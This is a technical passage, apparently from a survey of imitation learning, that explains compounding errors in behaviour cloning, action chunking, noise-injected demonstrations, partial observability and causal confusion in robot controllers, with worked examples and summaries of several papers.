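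The experiment involved one task and a small dataset, and He and colleagues do not know whether the copying would persist with much more data. The arm also had a second camera on its wrist, so part of the input may have remained familiar when they replaced the fixed camera's view. The experiment did not test for drift towards the average action, which would require a controller trained with squared error. That such a controller drifts this way is a hypothesis drawn from image and text networks, and an engineer would have to measure the outputs on the actual machine before relying on it. That measurement would cover only a single decision, before the resulting movement had changed what the robot observes next.

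## Proofs about errors in the feedback loop

Recordings of a skilled demonstrator contain few mistakes, and so few examples of recovery. Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990 with ALVINN, a small neural network he trained to steer a van by imitating a person's driving. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings never showed how to steer back from the edge. Pomerleau added artificial examples by shifting the camera images sideways, as if the van had strayed, and pairing them with steering that would bring it back.

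Without such examples, each steering error could lead to a larger one. Several groups have since proved how large these compounding errors can become and under what conditions they stay small.

### A cost that grows with the square of time

The best-known result is in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). A task takes $T$ steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1. The demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. In situations from the demonstrator's runs, the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator's with probability $\epsilon$ per step.

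*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation based on the time of the first mistake. Until then, the clone has taken exactly the demonstrator's actions, so it has met the same kinds of situations and its error rate is still $\epsilon$. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. After that, the clone may be somewhere the demonstrator never went. The derivation assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, counting the step of the mistake itself. The expected extra cost is then at most

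$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;T^2\epsilon$$

For $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the sum is about 4.9 and the simpler bound $T^2\epsilon$ is 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected cost would be $T\epsilon=0.1$. So a clone that agrees with its demonstrator 99.9% of the time could still fail on a noticeable part of a 100-step task. Over 1,000 steps, $T^2\epsilon$ equals 1,000, which is the cost of failing at every step, so the bound guarantees nothing.

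This is an upper limit. A car on a mountain road without a barrier comes close to it, because one wrong turn ends the trip, but the same wrong turn on a wide, flat road may have almost no effect.

### Training on the clone's own mistakes

The obvious remedy is to collect data from the situations the clone gets into, as well as those the demonstrator gets into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced a method for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first train a clone on ordinary demonstrations. They let it control the robot, record the situations it gets into, and ask the demonstrator which action would have been right in each. They add these answers to the training data, retrain the clone, and repeat the process several times.

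The guarantee relies on a property called no regret, which means that, averaged over the rounds, the sequence of controllers does almost as well as the best single controller chosen in hindsight for all the data. Ross and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, a procedure with this property must find a controller that performs well in the situations that controller itself produces. This is a stronger result than a low error on the demonstrator's runs.

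DAgger requires engineers to let a half-trained controller run the robot, which may be unsafe, and to find an expert who can name the right action for each situation the controller gets into. People find this awkward for continuous actions such as steering, because they normally choose the angle by watching how the car responds. In a variant called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it starts to go wrong, and the engineers add these corrections to the training data.

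DAgger also depends on mistakes being reversible. Suppose a wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost before correct actions bring the robot back. If the clone errs at rate $\epsilon$ on its own runs, the extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon$, which is 0.5 in the example above when $u=5$. Expert advice cannot help a car that has already left the mountain road. This helps explain a result in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, that methods that can query an expert cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case.

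### A cart pushed beyond its recordings

A small example shows how sharply a clone's behaviour can change at the edge of its data. A cart's position $x$, measured from a target, changes at each step according to

$$x' = 1.1x + u + d$$

where $u$ is the controller's action and $d$ is a push from outside. Left alone, the cart moves 10% further from the target at every step. The demonstrator uses $u=-0.6x$, which turns the rule into $x'=0.5x+d$, so any deviation halves at each step. All the recordings lie between $x=-1$ and $x=1$. The clone copies the demonstrator perfectly in this range and outputs 0 outside it. (If the recordings were symmetric about the target, 0 would also be the best constant output.)

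A push of 0.6 now acts on the cart for three steps and moves it from 0 to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05. The demonstrator and the clone would have acted identically up to this point. When the push stops, the demonstrator would bring the cart back to 0.525 and then to about 0.26. The clone outputs 0, so the cart rolls on to 1.155. It is at $1.05\times1.1^k$ after $k$ steps without the push, which is about 11.4 from the target after 25 steps. If the push had stopped one step earlier, at 0.9, the clone would have brought the cart back just as the demonstrator would.

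The clone's error on held-out recordings is zero, so no ordinary test would reveal the problem. Ross and Bagnell's bound gives an extra cost of $T^2\times0=0$, which is correct for runs like those in the recordings. The bound does not cover the push, which is outside the training distribution. DAgger would correct the clone only if someone pushed the cart this hard during training.

The outcome also depends on the cart. Suppose the coefficient were 0.9 instead of 1.1, so that the cart drifted back towards the target by itself, and the demonstrator used $u=-0.4x$. The same push would still take the cart to 1.05, and the clone would again output 0, but the cart would then roll back to 0.945, where the clone's actions are correct. This example does not establish that compounding error is dangerous only for machines that are unstable by themselves.

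### Exponential growth in stable machines

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that this conclusion is wrong. They study machines whose next state is a smooth function $f$ of the current state and action, $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$. A smooth, deterministic demonstrator provides $n$ noiseless recordings of $H$ steps each. The learner does not know $f$ and cannot run the machine or ask for more demonstrations.

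The machines are stable in a strong sense. Start two copies of a machine in states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and give them different actions, $u_k$ and $u_k'$. Their distance must then satisfy

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x_{t+1}'\rVert\le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x_1'\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k-u_k'\rVert$$

with $\rho$ below 1, so the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues require this both when the machine runs without a controller and when the demonstrator controls it. That seems to rule out serious trouble, since each of the clone's errors has a fading effect. But a clone's errors depend on the state. If they grow with the deviation they cause, new errors can arrive faster than the old ones fade.

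The proof uses two machines that produce identical recordings. With round numbers in their construction, each machine has a state of two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and an action of two numbers, $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{Machine 1:}\quad p'=1.4p+0.6q+u,\qquad q'=-0.6p+0.2q+v$$

$$\text{Machine 2:}\quad p'=-0.9p+0.6q+u,\qquad q'=0.2q+v$$

With the motors off, both machines settle at zero. The demonstrator on machine 1 uses $u=-1.4p-0.6q$ and $v=0.6p$, and the one on machine 2 uses $u=0.9p-0.6q$ and $v=0$. On either machine, one step of its demonstrator's actions brings $p$ to zero and shrinks $q$ to a fifth of its previous value.

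Now suppose every recording starts with $p=0$. Then $p$ stays at zero, both demonstrators use $u=-0.6q$ and $v=0$, and nobody can tell from the recordings which machine produced them. A smooth clone that copies these actions has the form $u=ap-0.6q$ for small deviations. The recordings don't determine $a$, just as they didn't determine the slope of the line-following network beyond its data. On machine 1 the deviation then follows $p'=(1.4+a)p$, which shrinks only if $a$ is between −2.4 and −0.4. On machine 2 it follows $p'=(a-0.9)p$, which shrinks only if $a$ is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value works for both machines. The best compromise, $a=-0.25$, makes the deviation grow by 15% per step on either machine, so it is 33 times as large after 25 steps.

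A controller that did nothing would be safe on both machines, but it would not imitate the demonstrator. On machine 1, the influence of $q$ on $p$ limits $p$ when the motors are off. The copied term $-0.6q$ cancels that influence, and the clone has not learned what the demonstrator would have put in its place.

The clone also needs a first small error in $p$ for this growth to act on. In the full proof, half the runs start in a separate region, where the demonstrator's action follows a curve that no learner can recover exactly from $n$ examples. The remaining error, $\epsilon_n$, shifts $p$ away from zero at the next step. Some learning method can keep the error on the demonstrator's runs to a constant times $\epsilon_n$. But for any method that returns a simple controller, the family contains at least one machine on which the extra cost in use is at least

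$$C_2\min\left\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how sharply curved the controller's function can be. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. A related theorem shows that such growth occurs with a fixed probability, so a few freak runs do not account for it.

A controller is "simple" here if its action is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise whose distribution is the same in every state. The theorem holds however the engineer trains such a controller, including by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings with rewards and never runs the machine. But the proof requires that the learner not know $f$, because otherwise it could restrict itself to controllers that keep that machine stable.

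For machines that are unstable without a controller, the factor becomes $2^H$, about a thousand after ten steps. This applies to every controller, however irregular or random it is and however much memory it has. The theorem holds only for machines with a large enough state, at least 43 numbers for a task of 100 steps, so it does not apply to a one-dimensional system like the unstable cart. Simchowitz and colleagues note that several strategies can limit the growth in one such system.

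### Demonstrations that are less than perfect

The two machines are indistinguishable only because $p$ is always zero in the recordings. A few recordings with $p$ slightly off zero would show whether the demonstrator responds with $-1.4p$ or $0.9p$, and the clone could copy that response. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the demonstrator keeps the machine stable, and the demonstrator's states are spread smoothly in every direction at every step after the first, then errors in ordinary behaviour cloning compound only to a limited extent. Once the training error is small enough, its multiplier grows in proportion to $H$ instead of exponentially. The machine does not need to be stable by itself.

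The spread has to include the directions in which the clone will err. Hundreds more flawless recordings with $p=0$ would not help, just as more driving in the middle of the lane would not have helped ALVINN.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turned this into a method for collecting demonstrations. In some of the demonstrations, a program adds random noise to the expert's actions before the motors carry them out, but records the action that the expert intended. The noise moves the robot off its usual path, so the recordings show how the expert returns to it. If noise occasionally pushed the cart to $x=1.2$, the recordings would include the expert's action there, $u=-0.72$, which was missing from the clone's training data.

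Zhang and colleagues prove that adding noise during the expert's demonstrations prevents errors from growing exponentially, even when the machine is unstable by itself, as long as the expert can stabilise it. Unlike DAgger, this method does not need an expert to label the clone's runs. In their simulations of a running two-legged robot, enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data in rounds. In a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than simple noise, which they attribute partly to the poor runs that the half-trained controllers produced. With a physical robot, adding noise can be risky because it jostles the expert near fragile objects or people.

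### Why discrete actions are easier

Language models and chess programs also learn by imitation, but they choose each word or move from a fixed list, and theoretical results are more favourable for discrete actions like these. In 2024, Foster and colleagues studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the demonstrator's choice. According to Simchowitz and colleagues' summary of the result, the length of the task may have no adverse effect in this setting.

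Ross and Bagnell's bound counts any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. A chess program can choose exactly the expert's move almost every time, and while it does so, it reaches only positions that occur in the expert's games. A motor command can be very close to the expert's, but it is almost never identical. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. From $n$ exact examples, a learner can get its typical error down to about $1/n$, yet the probability that its output differs from the true value at a new point is still 1. This makes $\epsilon=1$ in the bound, which then permits failure at every step.

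Engineers could divide the range of each motor command into bins, so that exact matches become possible again. But rounding introduces a small error, and Simchowitz and colleagues' results imply that this error can also grow exponentially. Proofs about word prediction therefore give little assurance about a robot arm, even when the language model and the arm's controller use the same type of network.

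### Committing to several actions at a time

Many recent controllers use action chunking, in which the network predicts a sequence of future actions and the robot carries out the first several before the network runs again. Engineers call this open-loop execution because new observations have no effect until the next prediction. It often raises success rates, even though the robot can't respond to errors between predictions.

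Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on stability. On the two machines above, the clone does harm by responding wrongly to a deviation at every step. If it instead commits to a long chunk of actions, it doesn't respond to a new deviation until the chunk ends, and the machine's own stability shrinks the deviation in the meantime. On machine 2, an uncorrected deviation in $p$ shrinks by 10% per step, to 43% of its size after eight steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponentially compounding error when the machine is stable by itself and the expert also keeps it stable.

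The condition matters because the unstable cart moves further away during every blind step. Many robot arms probably come close to meeting the condition, because their networks output target positions and a separate fast controller moves the joints to them. Together, the arm and this controller behave like a stable machine, since two arms that receive the same targets end up in nearly the same place.

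Simchowitz and colleagues tried several controllers on a simulation of the stable machine from their proof. The errors of a clone trained with squared error grew strongly. A diffusion controller did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. During the squared-error training, the error on held-out recordings fell while performance on complete runs got worse, so selecting the network with the lowest held-out error would have produced a worse controller. Random actions eventually beat every learned controller, because the machine settles by itself when nothing disturbs it systematically. The researchers designed the machine to be difficult, so the ranking is weak evidence of how these controllers compare on practical tasks.

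### A test of what long chunks are for

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested whether long chunks help by reducing compounding error. Their alternative explanation is that long chunks help because human demonstrators rely on memory. A person may pause before inserting a part, and a controller that receives only the last two camera frames cannot tell how long the pause has lasted. It may go on pausing indefinitely, whereas a long chunk covers both the rest of the pause and the insertion that follows.

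Their main test used a simulated arm that picks up a table leg and screws it into a tabletop. A diffusion controller predicted 15 actions at a time, and the researchers varied how many the arm carried out before the next prediction. They compared two scripted demonstrators, each of which provided 200 demonstrations. One based its actions only on the current and previous states, which the controller could also observe. The other had hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements. With the first demonstrator, the controller did best when it made a new prediction after every action. With the second, it did better when it carried out more actions between predictions.

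The researchers then applied a version of HG-DAgger. For each chunk length, they collected 50 failed runs, and a person marked the moment each started to go wrong. The simulator returned to that moment, and the scripted demonstrator completed the task from there. They added 40 of these corrections to the training data, retrained the controller, and repeated the procedure twice, marking 1,500 failures in all. If long chunks mainly limit compounding error, the corrections should have helped most at short chunk lengths and moved the best length towards one action.

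The results moved slightly in that direction for the demonstrator without hidden plans, but not noticeably for the demonstrator with them. In the latter case, the corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and screwing failures, while the arm kept repeating its alignment movements without ever inserting the leg. Those corrections came from the same demonstrator with hidden plans, so they may even have reinforced this behaviour, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. This half of the test is therefore weaker evidence against compounding error than it first appears.

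With only 100 demonstrations from the demonstrator without hidden plans, the controller did best when it carried out a chunk of four actions between predictions, which suggests that compounding error was important. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the results only slightly towards shorter chunks. Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding error is real but secondary once the data cover a moderate range of states.

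Zeng and colleagues disagree here with Zhang and colleagues, who had found that long chunks still helped on a simulated tool-hanging task with a demonstrator that used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment had too little data, or that removing the failed runs distorted the recordings, since the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time. They did not rerun that experiment to check. Their own tests of corrections and data size used one simulated task and a pretrained image encoder, and their error bars leave out differences between training runs.

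The two groups' results are compatible if feedback from a clone can both cause and correct errors. In Zeng and colleagues' furniture task, controllers that carried out long chunks often missed the socket or failed to react when the tabletop slid away. Frequent predictions helped because the controller's response to small deviations was mostly right. In Simchowitz and colleagues' proof, the controller's response is wrong for at least one of the two machines, and frequent predictions make the errors worse. A controller trained on more varied data is more likely to respond correctly.

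### Another controller takes over

Ross and Bagnell's bound assumes that a controller never recovers from its first mistake. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on this assumption. The controller in the experiment keeps the demonstrations and uses them while it runs. For each new state, it retrieves the most similar demonstrated states, often several hundred. For each retrieved state, a network takes in that state, the action taken there and the difference between that state and the current one, and outputs an action. The controller averages these outputs.

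The researchers tested two simulated robots, an arm that stacks cubes and a one-legged hopper. They let an ordinary clone control each robot in a run that they knew would fail. Every ten steps, they copied the simulation and let the retrieval controller take over in the copy. The retrieval controller could still score highly when it took over during roughly the first half of the stacking run and the first 80% of the hopping run.

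Both controllers had learned from the same kind of demonstrations, without any extra examples of recovery. For much of these runs, then, the robot could still have recovered, and the demonstrations contained enough information for it to do so. The clone failed because of what its network had learned from them. However, the experiment covered only two tasks and cannot show how often a failing clone could still recover.

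In six other comparisons, Pfeifer and colleagues looked at the moment the clone began to fall behind the retrieval controller. Each time, the robot's state was less likely than 99% of the training states, but its differences from the retrieved states were familiar in size and direction. This fits their explanation that the network has learned how actions change over small distances and can apply this just outside the data. In the cart example, such a network could learn that the action changes by −0.6 per unit of distance and continue the pattern at 1.05.

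Pfeifer and colleagues also argue mathematically that smoother controllers accumulate error more slowly. But their inequality multiplies the existing deviation by a factor at each step, so it rules out exponential growth only if that factor is at most 1. Simchowitz and colleagues' two machines show that smoothness alone cannot guarantee this, so Pfeifer and colleagues' experiments support the method better than their proof does.

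### From worst cases to ordinary robots

A worst-case theorem of this kind shows that a given method fails on at least one machine in a family, but not what proportion of real robots behave like that machine. Human demonstrators wobble, overshoot and correct themselves, so their recordings contain some of the variation that a perfect demonstrator's recordings would lack. Whether that variation is wide enough, and in the right directions, depends on the task and the person.

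The positive theorems have a similar gap. To rely on chunking, an engineer needs to know that the arm is stable in the sense of the inequality above, with known $C$ and $\rho$. A fast position controller makes this plausible while the arm moves freely. But when the gripper touches something, a tiny difference in position can decide whether a peg enters a hole or jams against the rim, and the two motions do not converge again. The exponential results also assume smooth motion, so many manipulation tasks that involve contact fall outside both sets of theorems.

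These proofs also assume that the robot is the same in training and use, and most assume that the controller observes the full state. In them, the clone leaves the states covered by the demonstrations only through its own errors. On a real robot, a push, a heavier load or a worn motor can cause the first deviation, as the push did with the cart, and the error rate on demonstrations does not predict the size of that deviation. As in recovery benchmarks, engineers have to disturb the robot or a simulation of it to find out whether the controller returns from such a deviation.

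## Studies of information the controller cannot see

Most of the proofs about the feedback loop assume that the controller observes the full state of the robot and its surroundings. Real sensors leave much of it out, even when every reading is correct. A camera cannot see behind the robot's own arm, and a single image does not show how fast anything is moving.

### One image, two right actions

The standard mathematical model of partial observability is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has states $s_t$, actions $a_t$, a rule $T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. The controller receives an observation $o_t$ instead of the state, and different states can produce the same observation.

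*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a robot arm moves a block from one side to the other. When the arm holds the block halfway, the current image may look the same whichever side the block came from, although the arm should move left in one case and right in the other. A controller that receives only this image has to respond the same way in both cases. If it were trained with squared error on equal numbers of each, it would average the two movements and not move sideways.

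The missing fact is in the earlier images. A belief state summarises such evidence as a probability for every possible state, given all observations and actions so far. After each step, Bayes' rule updates it:

$$b_{t+1}(s')\propto P(o_{t+1}\mid s')\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)$$

The sum predicts where the last action led, and the factor in front of it raises the probability of states that fit the new observation. The belief state contains everything from the past that matters for choosing the next action. Few neural network controllers calculate it explicitly. Engineers usually give the network a window of past observations, or a recurrent design that passes numbers from one step to the next. Training may or may not produce something equivalent to the belief state.

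Suppose a robot's camera cannot show whether a door opens by pushing or pulling, and 90% of the doors in training opened by pushing. The robot should push first. If that fails, the probability that the door opens by pushing drops from 0.9 to 0, and the robot should pull. In a new building, 80% of the doors open by pulling. A controller that always pushes receives the same image after a failed push as before it, so it pushes again, and it opens only 20% of the doors no matter how often it retries. A controller that switches after a failure opens 20% at the first attempt and the rest at the second.

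The switching controller starts with a badly wrong assumption about the new building, so it needs one extra attempt at most doors. The two controllers would have scored 90% and 100% in a test on the training buildings, which would have given little indication of how much they differ in the new one.

### How limited training data hide the answer

Suppose the shape of each door's handle shows which way the door opens. The image then determines the right action, so the task is fully observed. But a network trained on a few hundred doors may have learned to recognise those particular handles and may misread new ones. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this makes the task partially observable after all, because the training data do not settle how to read a new handle.

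Their formal version starts with a probability distribution over environments $\mathcal{M}$, each with its own rules for movement and reward. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ rule some of these out and leave a posterior distribution $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$ over the rest. A run in use is then like a game in which someone draws one environment from this distribution, keeps it fixed, and lets the controller observe the state $s$ but not which environment it is in. This is a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(\mathcal{M},s)$, and Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP. If the initial distribution was right, the expected reward of a controller $\pi$ in use equals its expected reward in this game:

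$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{\text{po}}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

The best controller for new environments generally needs memory, because the outcomes of its earlier actions are evidence about which environment it is in. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides no incentive to learn this use of memory. Once a network has memorized how to open each training door, its first attempt always succeeds during training, so learning what to do after a failure would not increase its reward.

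Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. Looking through the windows of every enclosure succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading a map succeeds every time in the training zoos, so the robot learns to use the map. If it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would have been the better choice. The argument holds even if the new zoos come from the same distribution as the training zoos.

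A controller can choose the best action in 99% of the possible environments and still do worse than one that acts at random. Suppose an action earns 1 point in those environments and loses 200 in the remaining 1%, while doing nothing scores 0. Always taking the action loses about 1 point per step on average, and tossing a coin between it and doing nothing loses half as much. The best overall choice may also be an action that isn't the best in any single environment. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and each of two actions earns 1 point in a different one and loses 2 in the other. A controller without memory should then stay still.

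Randomness can partly replace memory. Ghosh and colleagues show that when a robot can retry, the best memoryless controller chooses each option in proportion to the square root of the probability that it is correct. With the training doors, this means pushing 75% of the time and pulling 25%. In the new building, such a controller would fail about 2.5 times per door on average, compared with 0.8 times for the controller that switches. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere does not work, because the controller also acts randomly in situations it has mastered.

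The equality above depends on the initial distribution, so it is not guaranteed to hold in an environment that the distribution left out, such as a building with sliding doors.

### Experiments with repeated guesses and new game levels

Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument with a task much like the door example. A controller had to identify which of ten types of clothing a small photograph showed. It lost 1 point for each wrong guess and could guess again at the same photograph, up to 20 times. They trained the controller with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, on 10,000 photographs and tested it on new ones. The controller gave the same answer at every attempt, so it lost 20 points whenever its first guess was wrong.

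The study compared DQN with two other controllers. One guessed at random after a first mistake and would then lose about 9 points on average. The other tried the remaining types in order of probability and could lose at most 9. All three did equally well on the training photographs, but DQN did worst on the new ones.

Their larger experiment used four games from Procgen, a collection of computer games that generate new levels automatically. The controllers trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. The researchers compared PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, with their own method, LEEP. LEEP trains four controllers on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from their combination. The combination gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, rescaled so the probabilities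 add up to 1. The combined controller therefore tries a wider range of actions where the four disagree.

Over five training seeds, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. When the researchers cut the Maze training set to 50 levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random controller it had started from, a decline that LEEP avoided.

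The photograph task isolates the mechanism better than the games do. LEEP has no memory, so its results test only the part of the theory that concerns randomness. Four unlinked controllers used together also beat PPO, though by less than LEEP did, so some of LEEP's gain comes from combining several networks.

### The brake light and the copied action

Although memory is useful, extra information has often made cloned controllers worse. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain why with the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on in almost every frame in which the driver is braking, so a network trained on images that include the dashboard can achieve a low error by braking only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the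 car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered can't see the light, so it has to use the pedestrian to decide when to brake.

De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, more widely known as causal confusion. The network relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. This does no harm on held-out recordings, because the demonstrator is still driving and the light still accompanies the braking.

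"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested how including the previous action in the observation affects controllers trained to imitate demonstrations. The tests used two simulated control tasks (MountainCar and the one-legged Hopper) and three Atari games, where the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same with and without the previous action. Controllers that saw it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that did not, or never matched them. In Pong, the controller that saw the previous action had lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored worse in play.

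De Haan and colleagues also cite a simulated driving study by Wang and colleagues, which compared a controller that received the car's past path with one that did not. The controller with the history predicted held-out actions better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83, compared with 0.99 for the other. But it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 2.6, so the difference in distance is the more reliable result.

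In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) trace many such cases to one shortcut, repeating the previous action. If a driver brakes at a red light for 300 frames and then accelerates for 300, a network that repeats the driver's previous action is right in 599 of the 600 frames. When that network drives, the previous action is its own, so it brakes forever. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that even when past actions are not supplied as an input, networks commonly learn to recover them from successive observations. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes the same fault in a car that brakes late for a pedestrian, or not at all.

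Wen and colleagues tested for copying by training a separate small network to predict each action from the nine before it. They applied it to six simulated robots whose controllers received joint positions but not velocities. In all six, the network predicted the clone's actions more accurately than the demonstrator's. For the hopper, its error on the clone was about an eighth of its error on the demonstrator. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

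History still helped in five of the six tasks. The walker's reward rose from 363 with one observation to 592 with two, compared with 2,428 for the demonstrator. These results don't support a general rule that memory harms cloned controllers. The velocity information helped the clones, but copying prevented them from using it fully.

### Finding or removing the false cue

Recordings alone may not reveal which inputs are false cues. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input shared with the demonstrator's action. The false cue shared 0.65 bits and the two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71, so the cue looked more important than one of the causes. Standard methods for finding causes in recorded data also failed, because the previous state and action already determined nearly everything.

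Their remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of the inputs, then run it with different subsets and keep the subset that got the highest reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, after some tens of runs, this performed nearly as well as the clones trained without the false cue. The method requires letting faulty controllers run the machine, and it works well only if each input number represents a separate fact. For the games, another network first had to split the image into such numbers. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead deliberately changed the starting state, so they didn't need to question the demonstrator or measure reward. They demonstrated this on two simple simulated systems.

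Wen and colleagues removed the cue by training the controller against a second network, which tried to recover the previous action from the controller's internal features. The controller learned features that made this difficult, but it could keep any information the previous action shared with the next one, since a good controller may need it. The walker's reward rose to 1,296. For the hopper, a version of the method had roughly ten times the plain clone's error on held-out actions but more than twice its reward, so held-out error again predicted reward poorly. The method requires someone to identify the false cue in advance, and Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet on tasks with camera images.

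### Long histories in newer controllers

Torne and colleagues tested whether diffusion controllers also copy their previous actions, and found that they instead rely too little on the past, even with 16 past observations as input. In three simulated tasks, the diffusion controllers' actions were far less predictable from their previous actions than the demonstrators' were. Older controllers trained by regression relied too much on the past, and their actions were more predictable than the demonstrators'.

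The proposed remedy, past-token prediction, trains the controller to output its past actions along with its future ones, so it has to retain information about the past actions. While the robot runs, the controller can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose past actions best match those it took.

They tested past-token prediction on four physical tasks that require memory, such as counting two scoops or replacing an old mug with a new one. Controllers without history succeeded in 15% of runs on average. With plain history, success was close to zero on three of the four tasks, but with past-token prediction it averaged 70%. Controllers without history miscounted scoops or replaced the wrong object. Those with plain history missed grasps and placed things inaccurately, so adding the history had damaged skills that did not depend on it.

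*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) offers the more general explanation that demonstrations cover too few of the possible histories. In one simulated task, a robot enters a seven-digit password by pressing buttons. If each press may take one, two or three attempts, there are $3^7=2{,}187$ patterns of attempts for the same password. A skilled demonstrator rarely misses, so the demonstrations include little more than one of these patterns. When the robot misses a button, its history is therefore unfamiliar, even if its current image is familiar.

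One study trained the network to report how many buttons it had pressed, which was the fact it needed. The reports became more accurate on held-out demonstrations. On the controller's own runs, however, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and success at the task fell from 56% to 19%. Training the network to represent the count did not help, because it learned to infer the count from cues that held only in the demonstrations.

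Their results also bear on action chunking. Controllers trained to predict 50 actions at a time represented the history better on their own runs than those trained to predict 10, and this advantage remained when the robot carried out only 10 of the 50 actions before the next prediction. Long chunks may therefore help partly by changing what the network learns in training, not only by changing how the robot executes actions.

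Sobol Mark and colleagues replace the full history with a few key images, such as those taken at each button press. A pretrained vision-language model picks these out by answering simple questions about the images. All 2,187 patterns of attempts then reduce to nearly the same input. On four tasks that require memory, performed by physical two-armed robots, they report a success rate 70% higher than that of the best alternative. But an engineer has to define the key events for every task, and the controller is no longer trained entirely from scratch.

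The two groups disagree about whether to freeze the image encoder. Torne and colleagues train it on short histories, then freeze it, and report no loss in performance. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing made controllers with history substantially worse, and suspect that it contributed to the poor results others had reported for plain history. They also found that past-token prediction helped only under certain conditions. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) aims to extend histories to 80 steps. The disagreement would matter more at that length, because training an encoder on every image takes a lot of computation.

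### Imitating a better-informed teacher

The demonstrator may also act on information that the controller never receives. Engineers often create this situation on purpose. They first train one network, the teacher, in simulation with exact information such as the distance to every obstacle. They then train a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's actions from camera images. Human demonstrators can cause the same problem. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that a person handling objects often senses much more than the robot does.

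*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives an example with a corridor. Say it runs from −10 to 10, the robot starts at 0, and the goal is at one end or the other with equal probability. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight there in 10 steps. The student sees only one position in each direction, so the whole middle of the corridor looks the same to it. Half of the teacher's actions there are to the left and half to the right. The student learns this average:

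$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)\mid o\right]$$

It therefore steps left or right at random. Even if it has learned to turn back from an empty end, it needs 244 steps on average to reach the goal. A robot with the same vision and a memory could walk to one end and turn back if the goal was not there, which takes 19 steps on average.

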